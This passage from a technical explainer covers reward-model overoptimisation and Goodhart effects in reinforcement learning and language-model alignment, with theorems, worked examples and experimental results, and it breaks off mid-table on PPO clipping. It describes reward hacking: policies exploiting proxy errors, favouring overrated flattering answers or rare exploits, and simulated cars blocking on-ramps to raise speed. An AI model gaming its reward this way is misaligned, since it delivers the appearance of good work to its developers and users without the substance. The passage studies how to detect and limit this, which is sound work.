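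Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The following figures assume that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero.

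| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point on the path | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful until all four attributes reach 5, and harmful after that. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because any two would end at 7.1 with the others at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimising any pair eventually lowered utility below its starting level.

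Their first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The outcome need not be bad if the minimum is tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which it is as bad as one likes. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Full optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below if

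- the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every value of u; and
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Roughly, the first condition means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without being certain to do such damage. In the recommendation example, the floor of zero violates the second condition for low values of u, so utility stops at 14.1.

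Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to interpret. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is utility, sᵢ is the value of attribute i, and C measures the use of resources. Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The compactness condition holds if every sensitivity declines towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resource cost of raising an attribute never falls below some positive rate.

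*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) links the result to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human value is "fragile", meaning that optimising the world for a slightly altered version of it would produce a world without value by the original standard. The theorems cover a narrower class of errors. They assume that every attribute competes for resources, whereas a chatbot can often be more polite without being less accurate. They also assume that the proxy gives some attribute no weight, so they don't cover a learned reward model that gives well-being a small positive weight, although optimising that model could still do harm.

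### Updating the proxy as the system moves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, assuming that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, in which case a suitable proxy would match true utility in every state the robot could reach. This is difficult because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to observe the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off.

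With no further assumptions, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guaranteed result, because a robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one before the person could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one.

For a proxy that can include J attributes, the person then picks the J with the highest current sensitivities. The proxy is the true utility function with all other attributes frozen at their present values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. This holds because the gain from moving resources to more sensitive attributes grows in proportion to the step, while the error grows with its square, so the gain is larger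 for small enough steps. Each proxy is therefore valid near the state where it was chosen, much as a tangent approximates a curve near the point where they touch.

In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the correct proxy at the time. At the best point, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop the robot or change the proxy.

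The guarantee holds over a whole run if the robot never leaves the current neighbourhood between updates, so a faster robot needs more frequent supervision. The guarantee also fails when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which can happen far from the optimum. If three attributes start at 1 and the fourth at 9.85, utility is only 12.85 out of a possible 20, but no two attributes stand out as the most sensitive. Combining the two remedies avoids this. At each update, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the optimum.

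The person needs to know the current sensitivity of every attribute, including those left out of the proxy. The method therefore suits designers who can recognise what matters now but can't express all of it in one permanent objective. It would not help with an attribute that nobody had noticed.

### How a straight-line reward can turn against the goal

In the examples so far, the true objective is curved and the proxy doesn't match that curvature. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that overoptimisation can occur without curvature. The paper assumes that the true objective and the proxy are both ordinary expected rewards, and therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The proxy's error is the same for every policy, and the true objective starts to fall because of the limits on what a policy can do.

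The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners are all deterministic policies. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For one prompt with three possible answers, it is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer, and on each edge one answer has zero probability. More generally, a policy reaches a face when it stops taking some action in some state.

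Each reward defines a direction through the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after discarding any component that affects all policies equally. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, moving from the interior straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

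When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer move in that direction. The steepest way to raise the proxy is then to move along the face, in a direction that may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward.

For example, a prompt might have three answers with true rewards of (0.8, 1.0, 0) and proxy rewards of (1.0, 0.8, 0). The proxy ranks the top two answers in the wrong order, and the angle between the rewards is about 22 degrees. Steepest ascent on the proxy from a uniform policy goes as follows.

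| Point on the path | Probabilities | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reaching the edge | (0.56, 0.44, 0) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| End | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At first, the policy raises both the proxy and the true reward by moving probability away from answer 3, which scores badly on both. Once answer 3 has no probability left, the policy can raise the proxy only by moving probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which lowers the true reward. The true reward falls because the policy has run out of changes that raise both rewards, not because the proxy has become less accurate.

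The true reward does not always decline when the policy reaches a face. If the proxy had ranked the first two answers correctly, the true reward would have kept rising along the edge. A decline is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because the proxy rises more slowly along each new face.

To see how often the true reward declines, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, blended them to produce proxies at various angles from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This shows that the effect can occur without a specially constructed example, but the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards,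 so it is not an estimate for chatbots.

### Stopping before the rewards disagree

If designers can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop before any decline. Any direction less than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction must raise every reward within the limit. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖μᵢ₊₁ − μᵢ‖ < sin(θ) ‖R‖.

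Here J is the expected proxy reward, μᵢ is the occupancy measure of policy πᵢ, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after the same adjustment as for the angle. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. If that rate only falls during training, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case true reward of any on the path.

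In the three-answer example, a limit of 22 degrees permits directions up to 68 degrees from the proxy's direction. The direction along the edge is 79 degrees away, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 0.89, before the true reward falls to 0.80. But if the proxy had been exactly right, the same rule would have stopped training at 0.91, which is 0.09 short of the maximum.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it often lost a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in a grid where the agent could slip off a cliff. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average. The losses arise because training stops as soon as any reward within the limit could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. They were smaller when the proxy was close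 to the true reward.

Applying the rule to a language model would be harder. The occupancy measure has an entry for every possible text, so developers could only estimate it from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may be resource-intensive and noisy. Developers would also need a reliable value for θ, because the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule if θ is too low, and training stops earlier than necessary if it is too high.

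Karwowski and colleagues suggest improving the proxy at the stopping point instead of ending training. Whenever the next step might lower the true reward, their algorithm obtains a more accurate proxy and then continues. They prove that it reaches the optimal policy if these updates reduce the possible angle towards zero. In the three-answer example, the update would happen when only answers 1 and 2 remained, and one reliable comparison between them would identify the best policy.

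## How far can a policy move before the true objective falls?

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Two other quantities limit the damage for any reward model: how much its errors vary across the old policy's answers, and how far the new policy has moved.

### Bounding the error in the estimated gain

Let e(y) be the reward model's score for answer y minus the true reward, so that e is positive for overrated answers. When a policy moves from an old distribution Q to a new one P, the estimated gain differs from the true gain by

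Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) e(y).

An error that is the same for every answer cancels out, because the changes in probability sum to zero. Subtracting ē, the average error under Q, from every e(y) therefore changes nothing. Multiplying and dividing each term by √Q(y) then gives

Σ [√Q(y) (e(y) − ē)] × [(P(y) − Q(y)) / √Q(y)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. The first sum of squares is the variance of e under Q, and the second is the chi-squared divergence. So

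|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ SD(e) × √χ²,

where SD(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the old policy.

Suppose a reward model overrates flattery by one point, and the probability of the flattering answer rises from 10% to 40%. The standard deviation of the error is 0.3 and chi-squared is 1.0, so the bound is 0.3, which equals the actual error. If the probability instead rises from 1% to 31%, the standard deviation is 0.1 and √χ² is 3.0, so the bound is again 0.3. The bound is always exact with two answers, but with more it is exact only if the policy changes each answer's probability by a percentage proportional to how overrated the answer is.

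Because the bound assumes the worst case, it grows quickly. Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise a score without training: draw n answers from the old policy and return the one with the highest score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that its divergences from the old policy are at most

chi-squared = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1)

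KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, the chi-squared divergence from the original policy is 499 and the KL divergence is 5.9 nats. A reward model error with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the original policy could then distort the estimated gain by up to 2.2 points.

### A smaller bound when large errors are rare

KL gives a smaller bound if large errors are rare enough. The condition is that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that

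log E[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ σ²t²/2 for every number t,

where E is the average under the old policy. A normal distribution meets the condition exactly, with σ equal to its standard deviation. For other distributions, σ is at least the standard deviation and can be much larger.

The derivation starts from a standard inequality: for any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL plus log E[exp(f)]. Setting f = t(e − ē) and dividing by t gives

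error in the estimated gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2KL). With σ = 0.5 and a KL of 2 nats, the estimated gain can be wrong by up to 0.5 × √4 = 1.0. Mroueh states this inequality for rewards, but it holds for any function of the answer, including the error. He also gives a version for somewhat heavier tails, which adds a term proportional to KL itself.

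For small moves, chi-squared is about twice KL, so the two bounds nearly agree when σ equals the standard deviation. They separate as the policy moves further.

| Best of n | √χ² (multiplies the standard deviation) | √(2KL) (multiplies σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | 3.4 |

The KL bound is the better one at a large distance only if σ is not much larger than the standard deviation.

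### A guarantee that never turns down

To learn whether the true objective rises, the possible error has to be set against the gain in proxy reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest gain that any policy can achieve for a given KL. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales, with a smaller λ for a larger move. If the old policy's scores are normal with standard deviation s, this shifts their average up by s²/λ and leaves the shape unchanged. The KL is s²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

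gain in proxy reward = s√(2KL).

Subtracting the largest possible error leaves

true gain ≥ (s − σ)√(2KL).

With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, the policy is guaranteed to gain at least 1.0 at 2 nats and 2.0 at 8 nats. As long as σ is less than s, the guaranteed gain keeps growing however far the policy is optimised.

Experiments contradict this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against reward models and found that the true objective, as represented by a larger reward model, rose and then fell. At least one assumption behind the guarantee must therefore fail in practice. The proxy scores may not be normal far into their upper tail, training may gain less than s√(2KL) for the KL it uses, or σ may exceed s. The last is easy to miss because σ depends on errors too rare to appear in a sample.

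### How a rare exploit produces a peak

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of the old policy's answers are ordinary. Their true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's scores match them exactly. The remaining one in 1,000 is an exploit, with a true reward of −2 but a score drawn from a normal distribution around 4. The correlation between score and true reward is 0.98. Someone who checked 500 random answers would, more likely than not, see no exploits.

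The best KL-limited policies for this reward model perform as follows.

| KL (nats) | Share of exploits | Estimated gain | True gain | Gain guaranteed by chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.7% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.66 | 5% | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.91 | 8% | 1.44 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 2.51 | 29% | 2.65 | 0.50 | −2.75 |
| 6.61 | 75% | 4.99 | −0.99 | −28.7 |

The true gain peaks at about 0.9 nats. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.19, but the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 1.90, almost twice the standard deviation of the scores. The KL guarantee is therefore negative from the start. Using 0.19 for σ by mistake would give an error bound of 0.43 at 2.51 nats, where the actual error is 2.15. The chi-squared guarantee uses the ordinary standard deviation and stays positive past the peak, but it soon falls too far below the true gain to be useful. It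 also fails if the standard deviation is estimated from a sample without exploits, because the estimate is then zero.

Exploits spread quickly because the best policy weights answers exponentially by reward. An answer overrated by 6 points gains a factor of exp(6/λ) over a correctly scored answer with the same true reward. This factor is about 400 at λ = 1 and about 8,000 at λ = 2/3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this exponential factor governs the loss from an imperfect reward model in general, so the loss can grow sharply when designers relax the limit on KL.

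The peak also depends strongly on how rare the exploits are. If they were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the true gain would peak at 2.5 after 4.3 nats, rather than at 0.87 after 0.9 nats. A limit of 2 nats would be needlessly strict for the policy with the rarer exploits and too loose for the other, although random samples from the two policies would look almost the same.

### Heavy-tailed errors

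The errors in this example are rare, and each extra point of score still requires a substantial increase in KL, even when the errors are extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when extra score no longer requires much KL. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws, which describe the sizes of many natural and financial extremes, are heavy-tailed, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

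Their first theorem states that if the old policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an average score above M and a KL below ε. The proof chooses a high threshold t and gives all answers that score above t a total probability of c/t. Those answers score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

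(c/t) × log(c / (t × old probability of exceeding t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in the average score tends to zero as t rises. Suppose the old probability of a score above x is 1/x³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds more than a point to the average and requires a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. A similar gain with a threshold of a million requires about 0.00003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of one point would require at least 0.5 nats.

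The new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. If these scores are errors and true utility is light-tailed, the average score can be arbitrarily high while utility is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist for language models, but not that training will find them. Many other policies also have high scores, and which one training finds depends on the training process.

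Light tails rule out this failure, because a limited KL then permits only a limited gain in score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. This is because the factor exp(score/λ) is the product of exp(utility/λ) and exp(error/λ), and with independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of utility. Some of the policy's KL goes into raising the error, but its utility rises as if the reward model were perfect.

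In the example of the rare exploits, the errors have light tails but are not independent of utility, since the overrated answers are also bad ones. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They also say it is possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones they tested did not. Optimisation can favour worse answers even when the errors average zero at every level of utility. For example, if only mediocre answers have noisy scores, the highest scores will mostly belong to mediocre answers, and optimisation will favour them over excellent ones.

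To see which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal in each case except Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely include extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that changing it to do so 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by about 0.02.

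This is good evidence that a policy can't get enormous scores from Starling at a small KL divergence, although a stronger search might find exceptions. It is weaker evidence about Starling's errors, because the experiment had no true utility to compare the scores with. It also doesn't rule out the failure in the table above, which can occur without extreme scores.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

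The chi-squared bound requires the standard deviation of the error, which is hard to interpret when the proxy and the true reward have different units, as when average motorway speed stands in for total commuting time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation instead. It defines a correlated proxy as one whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

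The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed went with shorter commutes as long as the self-driving cars drove roughly as people do. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

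Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if both gains are in units of the corresponding reward's standard deviation under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

The proof applies Cauchy-Schwarz as above, but to the residual from a linear regression of the proxy on the true reward. This residual has variance 1 − ρ². The chi-squared divergence here is between the two policies' occupancy measures, so the bound also covers tasks with many steps.

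The factor 1/ρ seems to make a worse proxy better, but this is an illusion. Cauchy-Schwarz also limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the guaranteed true gain is at most

((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ) × √χ²,

which is 0.63√χ² for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27√χ² for a correlation of 0.5. To guarantee any gain at all, the policy must achieve 44% of the largest proxy gain possible for its chi-squared in the first case and 87% in the second. A policy that moves in directions irrelevant to the proxy soon loses the guarantee.

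For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards, but the lower bound is never above zero and so cannot guarantee improvement for any policy. With a correlation of 0.5, the task is equivalent to one in which two thirds of prompts have a good answer, with true and proxy rewards of 1, and a bad answer, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The base policy gives each half the time. The remaining prompts have only one possible answer, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the lower bound for that policy is −0.60. Much of the disagreement between the rewards comes from the prompts with only one possible answer, but it is still counted as a risk in the bound.

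Theory cannot settle when the bound is useful, so the experiments matter more. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments and penalised them for moving away from a base policy. One kind of penalty was based on differences in the policies' choices of action in each state, and the other on differences in their occupancy measures. Each kind had a KL and a chi-squared version. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each kind, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher is better.

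| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | (same as actions) |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted optimisation made the true reward worse in every environment. A penalty on occupancy improved on the base policy in all four environments where it differed from a penalty on actions. The glucose simulation illustrates why, because slightly smaller insulin doses change each action only a little but eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

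The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less certain. On the chatbot task, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than KL's variation between runs. The table also uses the penalty strengths that gave the highest true reward, which developers usually cannot measure. However, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to developers who have to choose a strength without that measurement.

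### The first measured curves

Asking people to judge every policy they trained would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimisation progressed.

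With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve.

| Method | Distance d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β²) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | exp(2α/β − 2) | β exp(α/β − 1) |

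For example, under best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true objective would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and the gain would disappear entirely at 16 nats. Under reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, it would peak at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 would move that peak to 20 nats, so a small error in the fitted coefficients can cause a large error in the predicted safe distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope at the starting point is infinite, which cannot be right, but they chose it because alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated worse.

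Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the gold score's variance divided by the proxy's variance. With a proxy variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, that fraction would be 0.75. Noise of this kind lowers α but cannot produce a peak. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the relationship between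 the two scores no longer holds, as happened with the straight-line reward model that kept rewarding detail past the best amount.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and the curves don't show where its scores differ from what people want. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes. If they do, the true objective could start to fall earlier than the gold score does.

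### Later tests of the curves

The same shape appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise, although they train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and so have no explicit proxy score to exploit. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

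*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) partly explains the single peak. It proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n and similar sampling methods has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, which can be a peak or a trough. This also holds when optimisation is measured by KL. Under these conditions, a true reward that has passed its peak will not recover with further optimisation, but the theorem doesn't show where the peak is.

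The most direct retest is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), in which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

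That peak score grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% when a third of the labels were flipped at random. Linear fits to M or √M were much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns from more comparisons clearly diminish. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%.

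A simple model accounts for the pattern. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ_R, and that a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can then gain more than

σ_R √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the familiar KL bound. The second is the most that can be expected from choosing the best answer the data cover. Once KL exceeds the second term, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound. They conclude that designers should let the KL limit grow with log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7 nats.

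The model explains why true reward stops rising better than it explains why true reward falls. Its proofs use an ideal proxy that assigns each answer its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder does not lower the true reward. Real reward models, by contrast, are overconfident about answers that their data do not cover. Aouad and colleagues simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, rather than running it, and found the same pattern.

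### Why one KL limit cannot suit every run

A KL limit that works for one optimisation method can be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and that its gold score peaked at a higher KL. Some changes to a policy, such as a different choice of synonyms, increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

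Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since compared the reward gained at each KL with the largest gain possible. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this maximum at every KL, whereas three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. The researchers scored the policies with the same reward used to optimise them, so overoptimisation does not explain the shortfall. A trained policy can therefore be at a large KL with little proxy gain to offset the possible error.

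The safe distance can differ even between models of one family trained in the same way. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares Pythia language models of three sizes, trained with a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models moved steadily away from the reference without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at a similar KL. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affects the peak, but they compared only two sizes and used a different training objective.

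No single KL limit is therefore safe for every task. A limit from an earlier run is at best a starting guess if the reward model, the amount of data, the policy or the algorithm has changed. Developers can use the bounds instead only if they know how large the reward model's rare errors are, and measuring those errors requires answers that the old policy seldom gives.

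## What do trust regions such as TRPO and PPO protect?

Trust region methods limit how far a policy can move in one update. The two best known are Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Researchers first tested both on video games and simulated robots, where a program computes the reward. The error these methods control would arise even with a perfect reward, because changing a policy also changes the situations that arise when it is used.

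### The states that the estimate gets wrong

The performance difference identity gives the exact gain from replacing an old policy with a new one:

J(new) − J(old) = Σ d_new(s) g(s).

The sum is over all states. Here d_new(s) is the expected number of times the new policy visits state s in one run, and g(s) is the average advantage, relative to the old policy, of the actions the new policy takes there.

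An algorithm can estimate g(s) from the old policy's samples by weighting each sampled action by the ratio of its new to its old probability. It can't observe d_new(s) without running the new policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore use the old policy's visits instead, as Kakade and Langford had done in 2002 for an earlier method, conservative policy iteration:

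estimated gain = Σ d_old(s) g(s).

Researchers call this estimate the surrogate. Suppose an answer has two sentences, and its reward is 1 if exactly one of them is a joke and 0 otherwise. The policy makes each sentence a joke with probability p, which starts at 10%. At first, the second sentence usually follows a serious one, so making it a joke usually raises the reward. As p rises, the second sentence follows a joke more often, but the surrogate still uses the original 10%.

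| Probability of a joke in each sentence | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0 |

The true gain peaks at 50%, although the reward is correct for every answer. An algorithm that maximised only the surrogate would keep adding jokes past that point.

The estimated and true gains have the same value and slope at the current policy. Their values match because the old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state, so g(s) is zero before the policy changes. Their slopes match because the difference between them is

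true gain − estimated gain = Σ (d_new(s) − d_old(s)) g(s),

and both factors are close to zero for a small update. Their product shrinks with the square of the update. In the example it is −2(p − 0.1)².

Schulman and colleagues also explain the square by having the old and new policies use the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of a single disagreement, so an error requires at least two. If the policies disagree with probability α at each step, the probability of this is of order α². At p = 20%, they disagree about each sentence 10% of the time and about both 1% of the time. When they disagree about both, the surrogate adds one point for each added joke, but an answer with two jokes scores zero. The error is therefore 1% of two points, or 0.02, as in the table.

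### TRPO's limit on each update

Matching slopes show that a small enough step will help, but not how small it must be. Schulman and colleagues prove that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + estimated gain − C × (largest KL divergence in any state),

with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest possible advantage, ignoring its sign, and γ is the discount factor, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. If the policy doesn't change, the right side equals J(old). A policy that maximises the right side therefore can't be worse than the old one.

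The penalty is too severe for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 nats would be 396 points. TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and uses the average KL divergence over the states visited instead of the largest. Each update then has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and subsequent rewards.
2. Use these samples to estimate the surrogate and the average KL divergence for any candidate policy.
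3. Approximate the surrogate by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic, and find the direction that gains most within the limit.
4. Search along that direction for a step that improves the surrogate and respects the limit.

The algorithm then samples from the new policy and starts again. In the robot experiments, the limit was 0.01 nats per update.

The proof does not cover this version, because the average change can be low even when the policy changes a lot in a rarely visited state. The proof also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them. The experiments are better evidence that the method works. Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty failed to make the hopping and walking robots move forward. The researchers could enforce the limit in every state only on a pole-balancing task, where the results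 were similar to those from limiting the average but learning was slightly slower.

### PPO's clipping

PPO aims for the same stability with ordinary gradient steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define r as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A as its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

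where clip replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The following values are for actions with advantages of +2 and −2.

| Ratio r | Value if A = +2 | Value if A = −2 |
|---|---|---|
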